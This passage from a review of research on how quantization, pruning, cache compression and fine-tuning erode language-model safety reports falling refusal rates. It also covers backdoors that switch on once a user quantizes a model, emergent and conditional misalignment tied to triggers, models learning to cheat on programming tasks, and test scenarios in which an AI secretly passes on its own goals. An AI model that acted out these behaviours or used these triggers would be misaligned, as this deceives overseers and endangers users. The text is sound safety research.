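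Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, checked whether a developer could skip safety tests if a compressed model still wrote well. The study covered 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with at most about 7 billion weights. In nine of them, text quality stayed within 2 points of the original or improved, while refusal of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of these nine were among the 11 copies made with AWQ or GPTQ. By contrast, copies in GGUF, a file format popular on personal computers, had refusal rates that moved by less than 3 points at 4 bits or more, according to the study's main judge model. A second judge model relabelled a sample of 11,470 answers and confirmed all nine cases.

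The worst case was a GPTQ-quantized copy of Llama-3.2-1B, whose refusals fell by 68 points while its quality score rose by 8.5. Quantization is unlikely to have improved the model that much, and the score is probably a crude measure of quality because it measures similarity to reference texts. But developers use such scores, and anyone relying on this one would have approved the copy.

Kaya asked whether the damage comes from the particular errors that rounding makes or whether any weight change of the same size would cause it. Rounding to 4 bits significantly changed two of the three models, in opposite directions. When Kaya supplied the opening of a compliant reply, Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content in 24.2% of cases, up from 18.0% before rounding. Llama-3.2-3B became more cautious, complying with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts (requests written to get around safeguards), down from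 45.0%. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognising harm.

Kaya then replaced the rounding error with random errors of the same size. Individual random errors moved the rates by up to several points either way, but their average effect was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real error reversed the estimated effect, and scaling the error changed the effect almost in proportion. Half the real error hardly changed Llama-3.2-3B's predictions of ordinary text, but it made the model comply 5.8 points less often.

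These results fit the expansion behind the robustness gap, in which the slope term cancels only when averaged over random disturbances. Rounding is a single fixed disturbance, so its slope term need not vanish, and reversing the disturbance reverses the term's sign. If this interpretation, which is not Kaya's own, is right, a model could be in a flat region and still lose refusals after an unfavourable rounding, and tests with random noise would not reveal the problem.

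The number of bits per weight does not determine whether quantization changes behaviour either. One 4-bit GGUF format left both models' behaviour unchanged, while another with the same number of bits shifted Qwen2.5-3B's. AWQ reproduced the change in Qwen2.5-3B but not the one in Llama-3.2-3B. The size of a change is also hard to measure. On the same test of Qwen2.5-3B, the shift was 19.4 points with human labels and 6.2 with the automatic judge, though the human estimate has a wide 95% interval of 6 to 33 points. Kaya labelled the replies alone, without knowing which copy had written each one. Much of the gap between the two estimates came from replies that hit the length limit soon after the model began to comply.

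Rounding can also bring back information that training had removed. *Unlearning* is further training meant to make a model forget specific information, such as private data, while keeping its other abilities. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that quantizing an unlearned model can restore much of the forgotten knowledge. Wee and colleagues cite a recovery of up to 83%. Unlearning methods change the weights very little to avoid harming other abilities, and rounding can erase such small changes. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.34, rounding to the nearest 0.1 turns both values into 0.3.

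Safety training also makes small changes, so in some models rounding may undo it in the same way and restore their earlier, more compliant behaviour. This isn't a general rule, because Llama-3.2-3B became less compliant and several of the copies in Kaya's and Kadadekar's studies hardly changed.

### Compressing stored activations

Companies that serve models also compress the *key-value cache*. For each token it processes, a model stores two lists of numbers in every layer, called keys and values, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. In long conversations this cache takes up much of the memory. Compressing it doesn't change the weights, but it adds rounding errors to the same computation.

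In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) compressed the KV caches of 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights, keeping the weights at 16 bits. Refusals collapsed at 6 bits in Qwen-2.5-7B but only at 2 bits in Gemma-2-9B. Removing one more bit increased Gemma-2-9B's loss of refusals from 0.8% to 91.8%. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals at 4 bits, although its perplexity rose by only 3%.

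These percentages count only requests that the model originally refused, so they can show lost refusals but not new ones. This matters little when a model loses nine refusals in ten, but it makes a loss of a few per cent hard to interpret. At 2 bits, Yi-9B stopped refusing 55% of the unsafe requests it had refused before, while its refusal rate on safe requests rose from 2.0% to 85.2%, so it had largely lost the ability to tell the two apart.

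Xu and colleagues attribute the differences between models to how the rounding steps are set. Suppose one channel (one position in the list of numbers) ranges from 0 to 100, while a channel important for refusal ranges from 0 to 2. If they share a 4-bit scale, the steps are 100/15, or about 6.7, so every value in the second channel rounds to 0. With its own scale, the second channel would have steps of about 0.13. Separate scales therefore preserve the values in channels important for refusal when those channels are among the ones with small ranges, as in some models, but help little in models where they are among the ones with large ranges.

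### Pruning

The simplest pruning rule, magnitude pruning, removes the weights closest to zero. Another common rule, Wanda, multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of the input it receives and removes the weights with the lowest products. For example, a weight of 0.01 with an input of 50 scores 0.5, and a weight of 0.1 with an input of 2 scores 0.2. Magnitude pruning would remove the first weight, and Wanda would remove the second.

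Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, gave 100 harmful prompts to six models before and after compression. They report the share of prompts on which the decision changed and the share on which a refusal was lost. After magnitude pruning of 20% of the weights, Llama-3.2-1B lost refusals on 14 prompts and Gemma-2-2B on 2. They conclude that compression systematically degrades safeguards.

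Li and colleagues' own figures show many changed decisions but hardly any consistent loss of refusals. With 4-bit quantization, Llama-3.2-1B changed its decision on 21 prompts but lost only 5 refusals. If both figures are shares of the same 100 prompts, as the whole-number percentages suggest, the model must have started to refuse the other 16. Across the six models, 4-bit quantization removed 34 refusals and added 46, and 20% pruning removed 44 and added 40. These totals do not prove that the models stayed safe, because Li and colleagues counted any answer containing a word such as "illegal" or "harmful" as a refusal. Some of the added refusals may therefore be compliant or garbled answers.

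In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) tested a different part of alignment, whether a model falls back on stereotypes. They asked 12,148 questions about people, with five seeds per question. The text never gave enough information to answer, so "unknown" was always correct. Pruning half the weights of Mistral-7B with Wanda raised perplexity only from 4.37 to 4.52, but it raised the share of stereotyped answers from 28.2% to 51.9%. Choosing at random among the three options would give 33%.

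The other two models showed the opposite pattern at the same level of pruning. Perplexity rose by 47% in Gemma-2-9B and 28% in Phi-3.5-mini, while their shares of stereotyped answers hardly changed. At 70% pruning, bias rose sharply in both. Removing weights at random broke all three models and made their answers about as stereotyped as random guesses. Mistral-7B was already heavily biased before pruning, so its bias score worsened only slightly, which is another case in which a broken model can look acceptable.

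Damage to a model can look like an improvement in safety. Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025) found in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* that toxicity scores fell at high levels of pruning, but they warn that the text may simply have become flatter and less coherent.

Pruning aimed at safety-critical neurons badly weakened safety in studies that Dashtbani and Dmitrienko cite. Removing 1% to 5% of all neurons was enough, and it had little effect on general ability. These studies don't show how often ordinary compression makes such a change.

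### Is safety more fragile than ability?

Many papers on compression report that it harms safety more than general ability, but the size of the difference depends heavily on how one expresses the loss. When Liu and colleagues stored Llama-3-8B-Instruct's weights at 4 bits, its attack success rate roughly doubled, while its general accuracy fell by 4%. In the same test, the share of harmful requests it did not comply with fell from 89.3% to 79.0%, a relative loss of 12%. By this second measure, safety still suffered more than accuracy, but the difference is smaller.

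Under the strongest weight noise, the same model lost 12% of its general accuracy. It lost 7% of its safe responses when scored by the HarmBench classifier and 15% when scored by Llama Guard. Whether accuracy or safety falls more therefore depends on both the disturbance and the scorer.

Other studies are also mixed. In Kadadekar's nine cases and in the Mistral-7B results on cache compression and stereotypes, safety failed while a standard quality measure barely changed. By contrast, compressing Llama-3.1's cache to 3 bits raised its perplexity to 31.0 but removed only 1.7% of its refusals. Storing Qwen2-7B-Instruct's weights at 4 bits reduced its general accuracy by about 2 points and lowered its HarmBench ASR from 29.7% to 27.7%. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that quantization usually degrades safety but can also strengthen refusal, and cites evidence that moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes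 preserves or improves trustworthiness.

There are two reasons to expect some models to lose safe behaviour before their perplexity gets much worse. First, refusal depends heavily on the first few words of a reply, so a small disturbance there can change the whole answer, whereas perplexity averages over thousands of words. Second, Xu and colleagues argue that refusal depends on only a few of the thousands of directions in a model's activations. If those directions carry one hundredth of the average signal energy, the same rounding noise is a hundred times larger relative to the signal there. Perplexity would barely change, because it depends on all the directions together. This second argument requires refusal directions to be unusually weak, which need not be true of every model.

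The evidence supports the narrower claim that good general-ability scores don't guarantee that safety has survived. In all 36 of Kadadekar's pairings of quality and safety measures, the two rose and fell together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others. A general-ability score can't replace a safety test if the direction of the relationship varies between models. Most of these studies used models with fewer than 10 billion weights. In the cache study, larger size helped the Mistral family, whose 24-billion-weight model kept its refusals at 4 bits, but Qwen-2.5-72B still lost 98.4% of its refusals at 2 bits.

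### Compression that tries to preserve alignment

If ordinary methods lose safety because nothing in their objective protects it, an obvious remedy is to add it to the objective. Wee and colleagues do this for 4-bit weights and activations. Their method adjusts the numbers before rounding so as to minimise

L = D(safe, quantized) − α · D(pretrained, quantized)

where D measures how much two models' next-token probabilities differ. The first term keeps the quantized model close to the safety-trained original. The second pushes it away from the pretrained model, which had no safety training, and looks only at the tokens on which the two reference models differ most. The weight α is 0.75.

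SafetyBench uses multiple-choice questions about safety, so it doesn't directly test whether a model refuses harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.6% at full precision, 57.5% with the best ordinary method and 60.1% with the new one. The new method's gain over the best ordinary method was only 0.8 points for Llama-2-7B and 0.3 for Qwen2-7B. With simple rounding, Llama-3.1-8B scored 37.5%, but its perplexity was 118, so rounding had damaged its general ability to predict text. Most of the improvement over simple rounding therefore came from better compression, and the alignment term added a little more.

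*Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses quantization to repair safety that fine-tuning has damaged. The method keeps activations for harmless prompts close to their original values and moves those for harmful prompts away from the harmless ones. In Llama-2-7B models fine-tuned on data with varying shares of harmful examples, the average rate of harmful answers was 7.6%, compared with 37.3% with no defence and 12.7% with the best alternative. Accuracy on the fine-tuning task fell by less than a point. The test used 8 bits, which leaves plenty of room for such adjustments, and it is unclear how well the repair would work at 4 bits. Attackers can use the same room for adjustment. Kaya cites work showing that they can prepare a model to behave well at full precision and misbehave once a user quantizes it.

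Patel and colleagues' pruning method reserves some channels for safety. When a prompt's activations look more like those for harmful prompts than those for harmless ones, the method keeps the channels most active on harmful prompts. With 30% of the channels removed, Llama-2-7B-chat refused 57% of the time, compared with 38% for the method they built on and 32% for random pruning. The protection depends on the method recognising that a prompt is harmful.

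Xu and colleagues' remedy for the cache requires no training. They compress one layer at a time to find where refusals are lost, then test whether using a separate scale for each channel helps there. Depending on the result, they keep the critical layers at full precision, use finer scales, or do both. This takes about 35 minutes on a GPU and recovered up to 97% of the lost refusals. The test predicted the right remedy for nine models, and for a tenth from a family they had not used to develop the test.

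All these methods work only if whoever compresses the model uses them. Someone who runs a standard tool on downloaded weights gets none of the protection. A developer can publish compressed copies that it has tested, or try to train the original model to tolerate ordinary rounding. Liu and colleagues take the second approach with zeroth-order refinement, a training step that compares the loss at slightly disturbed weights.

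## What returns when an aligned model is trained further

Further training can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data are harmless. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), using Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They trained both models further on popular public datasets, such as Alpaca and Dolly, that teach a model to follow everyday instructions. Then they gave the models 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories, and had GPT-4 score the answers for harm from 1 to 5.

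Safety fell in both models, though less than after training on deliberately harmful data. Qi and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old skill while learning a new one. The other is a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, so that training a model to do what users ask makes it refuse less often. If forgetting is the cause, almost any new data could reduce safety, but if the tension is the cause, the damage should come mainly from data that reward compliance.

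These models were from 2023, but Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, cite five later papers, two of them from 2025, as evidence that safeguards can still break down after further training on benign tasks. They found no such loss in their own test of benign fine-tuning, although they used different data and measured something other than refusal. Developers therefore need to test for this risk, and the result may differ from one model and dataset to the next.

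### The compression argument for elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that an aligned model tends to return towards its pretraining behaviour when trained further. This tendency, which they call *elasticity*, is a more specific explanation than forgetting. To make their argument, they treat a language model as a program for compressing text.

A model that predicts text well can store it in fewer bits. If the model gives a token probability p, storing that token takes about −log₂ p bits. This is the loss on that token in different units, so training to lower the loss is the same as training to compress the data better.

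No model of limited size can compress everything perfectly. Ji and colleagues picture a dataset as a tree of possible continuations, in which each branch has a weight that reflects how often it occurs. They assume that a model captures this tree only down to a certain depth, which is greater for larger models. If the model learns from several datasets, the weight of a branch is an average over all of them, in proportion to their sizes:

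p = (|D₁|p₁ + |D₂|p₂ + |D₃|p₃) / (|D₁| + |D₂| + |D₃|)

D₁ is the pretraining data, D₂ is the much smaller set of alignment data, and D₃ is an even smaller set of new data. The largest dataset dominates the average, so the model compresses it best.

According to the theorem, if the pretraining data D₁ is k times as large as the alignment data D₂, then as the new data D₃ grows, the model's fit to D₂ changes about k times as fast as its fit to D₁, give or take a constant factor. With a thousand times more pretraining data than alignment data, new data that barely affected what the model learned in pretraining could change its alignment about a thousand times as much. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

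The theorem assumes that the three datasets are statistically independent and very different in size, and that their branch weights all follow the same Pareto distribution, in which a few values are far larger than the rest. Ji and colleagues call this last assumption their main theoretical limitation.

A more serious problem is that the theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets together, whereas developers train on them one after another. Suppose replies to some kind of request are refusals in 5% of a million pretraining examples and 95% of a thousand alignment examples. The formula gives a combined refusal rate of 5.1%, so alignment training would hardly have changed the model. Real post-training changes behaviour a great deal because it comes last and uses its own data. The theorem leaves out this effect of order, which also makes later fine-tuning more effective.

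The direction of the predicted change is also doubtful. Ji and colleagues measure fit as a constant minus the compressed length, so a higher value should mean better compression, but they read it as worse compression. Taken literally, the theorem implies that the new data improves the model's fit to both older datasets. Models may still lose what they learned from small datasets most easily, but the support for this has to come from experiments.

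### Experiments on reversion

Ji and colleagues first tested whether it is easier to move a model back towards pretraining than further away from it. They fine-tuned three Llama models, saved a copy after each third of the training, and collected each copy's answers to new prompts. They then trained earlier copies on the answers of later ones, and later copies on the answers of earlier ones. Going backwards gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models, three datasets and three pairs of copies. The difference ranged from negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721) to substantial (0.2268 against 0.3229).

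A pull towards pretraining is only one possible cause of this consistency. The earlier copy's answers may be easy for a later copy to imitate just because the later copy has already passed through the earlier copy's state. Those answers may also be more predictable text.

In the second experiment, Ji and colleagues trained models in one direction and then in the opposite one. In the harmless version, models learned to continue film reviews in a positive tone from 1,000 to 10,000 examples, and then learned from up to 2,000 negative reviews. Models with more positive training started out more positive, but became negative faster once the negative training began. The decline then slowed, and these models ended up more negative than those with less positive training. Ji and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained models first towards safe answers and then unsafe ones.

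They interpret the fast fall as a rebound towards pretraining and the slower phase as resistance to moving beyond it. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, the rebound was stronger in the larger models, and a 72-billion-weight model also showed the basic pattern. The rebound also grew with the amount of pretraining, which they tested using copies of TinyLlama, a small open model, saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens.

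If these trends continue, elasticity would be worst in the largest models, which matter most. But larger models also tend to learn more from each example, which alone could explain the faster fall. The slowdown might only mean that the model had little left to learn from negative reviews. Most importantly, the second round of training pushed the model directly towards the behaviour it then showed, so a model that becomes negative after training on negative reviews may be returning to its earlier behaviour or learning something new. Ji and colleagues did not test whether a model also drifts back when the new data are unrelated to the behaviour, which a company with a harmless dataset would want to know.

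Their experiments also worked in reverse. Models that first learned to be negative rebounded when given positive examples. Elasticity, if real, is therefore not specific to safety, and it would protect good behaviour that a model acquired in pretraining.

### Stored or newly created

When a model refuses a request before fine-tuning but complies afterwards, safety training may have only suppressed a tendency to comply that the model learned in pretraining, or the model may have learned that tendency from the new data. Testing the same model before and after fine-tuning cannot show which explanation is correct.

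Fine-tuning can create behaviour that its data do not contain. In *emergent misalignment*, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025, a model learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour and then behaves badly in general. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original example, a model that praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice after learning to write insecure code.

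Even here, the behaviour is not entirely new. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Owain Evans, who directs the research group Truthful AI, suggests that fine-tuning changes the character the model plays. People who write sneaky, harmful code but are otherwise kind and honest are rare in the pretraining text, so a generally malicious character fits the new data more naturally. On this account, the model's knowledge of such characters comes from pretraining, and its tendency to act like one comes from fine-tuning. Evans adds that nobody has a full explanation. A model therefore has a stored disposition only if it was already inclined to behave that way, and knowing about the behaviour is not enough.

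The control for this is to build models that differ only in their early training, then give them identical post-training and identical later fine-tuning. Let y₀ be a model's rate of bad behaviour after pretraining, y₁ the rate after post-training and y₂ the rate after the later fine-tuning. The share of the post-training change that fine-tuning undoes is

r = (y₂ − y₁) / (y₀ − y₁)

which is 0 if nothing returns and 1 if the model goes all the way back. Imagine that model A misbehaves 60% of the time after pretraining and model B 10%, and that post-training brings both to 30%. If fine-tuning then takes A up to 45% and B down to 20%, r is 0.5 for both, and each model has moved halfway back to where it started. If fine-tuning takes both to 45%, r is still 0.5 for A but −0.75 for B. The new data have then pushed both models the same way, whatever their past. Someone who had tested only model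 A would have seen the same result in both cases.

### Different pretraining, identical post-training

Tice and colleagues tested whether a model behaves worse if its pretraining text often describes AI systems behaving badly. They compared four models with 6.9 billion weights each, pretrained on 500 billion tokens of web text and midtrained on another 50 billion.

The first of four models was trained on ordinary text. For the second, a keyword filter removed most documents about AI (9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data), and other documents replaced them. The last two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's synthetic documents described AI systems choosing a misaligned action, and the other's described them choosing an aligned one. Both sets were written as research papers, news articles, textbook chapters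 and stories, and explained why the AI had made its choice.

The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly pass on its own. The misalignment rate is the share of scenarios in which the model picks the misaligned option. All four models then received the same post-training on about 2.15 million example conversations and 260,000 pairs of answers, one better and one worse.

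The table shows misalignment rates on the 2,671 scenarios that the synthetic documents covered. After post-training, Tice and colleagues tested the models with two different instructions. One described the model as an AI assistant, and the other described it as a "helpful, honest, and harmless" AI assistant.

| Early training text | Before post-training | After, "AI assistant" | After, "helpful, honest, and harmless" |
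|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
| Most text about AI removed | 30.9% | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| Misaligned-AI documents added | 50.8% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| Aligned-AI documents added | 9.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% |

After identical post-training, and with the fuller instruction, the model trained early on text about aligned AI chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary model. The gap was almost as large on the 1,503 scenarios that the synthetic documents did not cover (7% against 31%), so the model had not merely memorised the right answers.

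In the third row, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI did better after post-training than the ordinary one. Yet two other models, which received such documents only late in their base training, did worse, at about 42% and 43%. Early data clearly affect the result, but the effect is hard to predict. Each model was trained only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

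Timing mattered less for the aligned documents. Adding them only in a final stretch of one billion tokens also gave a rate of 9% after post-training. The aligned documents lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability from 49% to between 45% and 47%.

In the last step, Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the models on a further 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming tasks. The models generally kept the misalignment rates they had at the end of post-training, regardless of their early training data, and the team saw no sign of elasticity. They had first reported a drift back towards earlier rates after a shorter run, but dropped that conclusion when the longer run, on a slightly different mix of data, did not show it.

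This is stronger evidence against elasticity where post-training had changed the model's rate more. With the "AI assistant" instruction, post-training had lowered the ordinary model's rate by less than 4 percentage points. The standard errors are about 2 points, so even a complete return would have been hard to see. But the rate for the model with misaligned documents had fallen from 51% to 27%, so a complete return would have been obvious. These comparisons are rough, since the tests before and after post-training used different prompts.

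The new data may also have been too similar to the data the model had already been trained on. The multiple-choice questions came from the midtraining data and the Python tasks from the same collection as the post-training data, while a new customer's dataset might be less familiar. The test also measured which option a model picks, whereas Qi and colleagues measured whether it carries out harmful requests. Both results can be right, because a model could become more willing to comply with harmful requests without becoming more inclined to deceive its developers in a multiple-choice scenario.

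Aligned documents in early training did not prevent emergent misalignment when Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on narrowly harmful data.

### Hidden does not mean buffered

Even if a later experiment found that an old disposition returned after fine-tuning, this would not show that safety training had been buffering it. The biologists who questioned Hsp90's role similarly argued that hidden variation can appear when a protein fails, even if the protein had not made the organism more robust in general.

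For a language model, buffering would mean that safety training reduces how much differences in the weights affect behaviour, including differences that did not occur during that training. To test this, researchers could apply the same weight changes to models with and without safety training, then count how many answers improve and how many get worse. If behaviour varies just as much in both groups, safety training has changed the model's usual behaviour without making it more stable.

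The results of Tice and colleagues show why buffering is easy to confuse with overwriting. Before post-training, the two models that received synthetic documents in the final stretch had misalignment rates of 0.9% and 73.5%. Afterwards, with the "AI assistant" instruction, the rates were 14.4% and 47.5%. Buffering could explain why the gap shrank from 73 percentage points to 33, but post-training narrowed it partly by making the better model worse, and any long course of shared training might make two models more alike by overwriting their differences. Differences that were only buffered could come back, unlike those that were overwritten. Benign fine-tuning left the rates of the four main models roughly unchanged, which fits overwriting somewhat better, unless the fine-tuning was too weak to disturb whatever was doing the buffering.

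### Misbehaviour that needs the right context

A disposition can also stay hidden until certain prompts bring it out, without any further change to the weights. Dubiński and colleagues call this *conditional misalignment*. They studied models that had been trained on harmful examples and then given a common remedy. These models passed ordinary tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the harmful training data.

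In one experiment, GPT-4o was fine-tuned on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish and secretly contained something poisonous. The rest were normal. The model then gave no misaligned answers to general questions, such as how to make money quickly. But 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question was about making money in the maritime industry, and 8.7% were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Its score on a test of truthfulness did not fall.

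Mixing the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations made the effect larger. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions, which had nothing to do with programming. But when it was told to write its answers inside Python code, the rate was 25.0%, and it was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code.

The experiment closest to ordinary practice trained models first on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful, harmless conversations, as a developer might do to repair a misaligned model. Afterwards, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers close to 0% of the time on standard questions and 0.41% of the time with the coding instruction. The latter is about ten answers out of 2,400, mostly to two of the eight questions. The repair had removed nearly all of the misbehaviour in both contexts, though the original GPT-4o gave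 no misaligned answers. Evans argues in the interview with Qureshi that even one seriously misaligned answer in a thousand could harm many people when a billion use a system. Still, the small remaining rate is much weaker evidence of hidden misalignment than the results of the mixing experiments.

Dubiński and colleagues also cite a more realistic case from Anthropic, whose researchers gave safety training to models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. The misalignment disappeared on tests that resembled chat, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model worked as an agent. The safety training had used chat-like prompts, so the good behaviour may not have carried over to other kinds of work.

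Another remedy, *inoculation prompting*, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable, so that the model doesn't take it as a sign of its general character. But the instruction can then become a trigger for the behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on innocuous facts that matched Hitler's biography, together with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. When tested without any instruction, models trained without the remedy said they were Hitler 31% of the time, while most of the inoculated models rarely or never did. With the training instruction, the inoculated models said so almost every time. They also did so at a substantial rate when instructed *never* to adopt an unexpected character.

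Training on answers the model itself had written helped in some cases. In a different experiment, it lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 21.6% to 11.6% when GPT-4.1 was given the exact instruction used in training. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped DeepSeek-V3.1. None of these experiments used reinforcement learning, so the remedy may work better in the training that large developers do.

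Waddington's flies are a partial parallel. They had normal wings at ordinary temperatures, and only a heat shock revealed which of them carried genes for a broken vein. Similarly, the original GPT-4o and a copy fine-tuned on a mixture with insecure code look alike on standard questions but differ under the coding instruction. If the weights are the genotype and the prompt is the environment, only a new environment reveals the difference between the genotypes. This comparison is an interpretation that Dubiński and colleagues do not make.

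Flies and language models differ in what the trigger has to be. Heat can expose hidden differences between flies even if their ancestors never experienced a heat shock. Conditional misalignment, however, appears in contexts that share features with the training data, because the model has learned to associate those features with a way of behaving. General stress, such as noise in the weights or unusual prompts, may therefore not expose it at all.

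A developer who knows what was in the training data can put similar cues into the safety tests. This is harder for someone who downloads a model and fine-tunes it, since they rarely know what data it was trained on before. Dubiński and colleagues think this person is unlikely to guess the triggers, and that searching for every possible trigger may be impractical.

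## Training for tolerance of small weight changes

A developer can't control what later users do to a released model's weights, but can disturb the weights during training so that the model learns to behave well anyway. Two main methods do this. *Random weight perturbation* (RWP) trains a model to do well on average when noise is added to its weights. *Sharpness-aware minimization* (SAM) trains it to do well under the most damaging small change. Researchers developed both methods for neural networks in general and have recently adapted them to the safety of language models.

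### Average loss and worst loss

Ordinary training looks for weights w with a low loss L(w). RWP instead minimizes

E[L(w + ε)]

where ε is random noise with standard deviation σ and E is the average over many draws. At each training step, the algorithm adds fresh noise to the weights, calculates the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) at the disturbed point, removes the noise, and then uses that gradient to update the original weights.

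SAM minimizes

max L(w + ε), over all ε of length at most ρ

Searching every direction for the worst change is impractical, so SAM approximates it with a single step uphill. If g is the gradient and ‖g‖ its length, the disturbance is

ε = ρ · g / ‖g‖

For example, with two weights, a gradient of (3, 4) has length 5, so a radius of 0.1 gives a disturbance of (0.06, 0.08). SAM then calculates a second gradient at the disturbed point and uses it to update the original weights. It therefore calculates two gradients per step, while RWP calculates one.

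Near a minimum, RWP adds a penalty of about ½σ² · tr(H) to the loss, where tr(H) is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. The exact version of SAM instead adds about ½ρ² · λ, where λ is the curvature in the sharpest direction.

The toy model with weights y and z shows what RWP gains and what it costs. Averaged over noise, its loss is

½(yz − 1)² + ½σ²(y² + z²) + ½σ⁴

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second term is lower when the weights are small and balanced. With σ = 0.05, the second term is 0.0025 for y = z = 1, which is a fifth of its value for model A and far less than its value for the fragile model B. Training on the averaged loss would therefore move towards y = z = 1, although all three solutions have the same ordinary loss.

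With more noise, the second term starts to outweigh the first. The averaged loss is lowest where yz = 1 − σ², so with σ = 0.5 the best model returns only three quarters of its input. When σ is 1 or more, the best model has both weights at zero. It always outputs zero, so it is very tolerant of noise but useless.

### Noise training in image classifiers

The most detailed comparison of the two methods comes from Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*. They were interested in analog chips, which save energy by storing each weight as a physical property of a memory device but can't store it exactly. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and then added noise to the finished weights. They scaled the noise to the largest weight in each group, so a model couldn't become more tolerant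 just by rescaling its weights.

The table shows the classifier's accuracy on new photographs, averaged over three training runs and ten draws of noise for each.

| Noise in training | No noise in test | Test noise 0.02 | Test noise 0.05 | Test noise 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3% | 77.2% | 56.2% | 47.1% |
| 0.02 | 78.9% | 77.6% | 67.1% | 50.1% |
| 0.05 | 78.7% | 77.7% | 70.4% | 56.6% |
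| 0.07 | 77.2% | 76.3% | 70.5% | 59.4% |
| 0.08 | 77.1% | 76.2% | 71.0% | 61.4% |

Training with noise of 0.08 lowered the undisturbed model's accuracy by about 2 points but raised accuracy at a test noise of 0.07 by 14 points. Evolutionary biologists describe the same kind of trade-off as "survival of the flattest", in which organisms that reproduce more slowly but tolerate mutations better outcompete faster ones once mutations are frequent.

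Training noise also doesn't need to match the noise expected in use, since some excess did at least as well as matched noise at every level tested. At a test noise of 0.07, matched training gave 59.4% and slightly excessive training noise gave 61.4%, a difference smaller than the typical variation of almost 3 points between draws of noise. At a test noise of 0.02, the advantage was negligible. All these figures are somewhat too high, because the researchers kept the version from each training run that scored highest on the noisy test itself.

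Excess noise provides a safety margin, which helps because a model tolerates noise less well on new examples than on its training examples. Jacobson and colleagues checked this on a second set of photographs, Tiny-ImageNet. On the training photographs, training with noise matched to the test level generally gave the lowest loss. On new photographs, the model trained with the most noise did best at every test level, although it had the highest loss on the training photographs.

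Their theory gives a formal reason. With high probability,

noisy loss on new data ≤ noisy loss on training data + h(‖w‖² / σ²)

where σ is the training noise, which must be larger than the test noise, and h is a function that increases with its input. More training noise raises the first term on the right but lowers the second, so the sum can be smallest when training noise exceeds test noise. This is only an upper limit on the loss, so it shows that excess noise could help but not that it must.

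### When large disturbances stall learning

SAM did better than RWP against weak noise and worse against strong noise. Its best accuracy was 79.1% at a test noise of 0.02, compared with 77.7% for RWP, and 53.6% at 0.07, compared with 61.4% for RWP. Making SAM's disturbances larger did not help. With a radius of 0.8, its accuracy at the strongest noise fell to 19.0%, compared with 47.1% for a model with no special training.

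Jacobson and colleagues traced this failure to the gradients. A disturbance that goes straight uphill reaches much steeper ground than a random one, so the updates quickly move the weights into flat regions, where gradients are small and training slows even if the loss is still high. The toy model has such a place where both weights are zero. The gradient and the trace are both zero there, but the loss for an input of 1 is ½.

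The problem was worst early in training, when updates are normally largest. The researchers therefore started with no disturbance and increased it gradually. At a test noise of 0.07, the gradual increase raised the best accuracy from 61.4% to 65.3% for RWP and from 53.6% to 60.2% for SAM. It also let SAM use a radius of 1.0 instead of 0.3.

Simulations of two real memory devices gave the same ranking. On the device with small errors, SAM with gradually increasing disturbances reached 80.8%, ordinary training 79.3% and RWP 78.9%. On the device with large errors, RWP reached 74.3%, SAM without the gradual increase 68.4% and ordinary training 65.6%.

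Under ordinary training, accuracy without noise kept improving until the end, but accuracy with noise peaked earlier and then declined. A developer who uses the normal test score to decide when to stop training may therefore choose a more fragile model. Strong RWP prevented the decline, whereas SAM only delayed it.

These classifiers are tiny compared with language models and were trained from scratch. Safety training starts from a model that already works, so stalling early on may be less of a problem. But developers would still have to choose between flatter and better-performing solutions.

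### Zeroth-order refinement

Liu and colleagues tried to make a language model's safety training more robust with *zeroth-order* optimization, which estimates the gradient from values of the loss alone. The method picks a random direction v, moves the weights a small distance β both ways along it, and compares the losses:

g = [f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)] / (2β) · v

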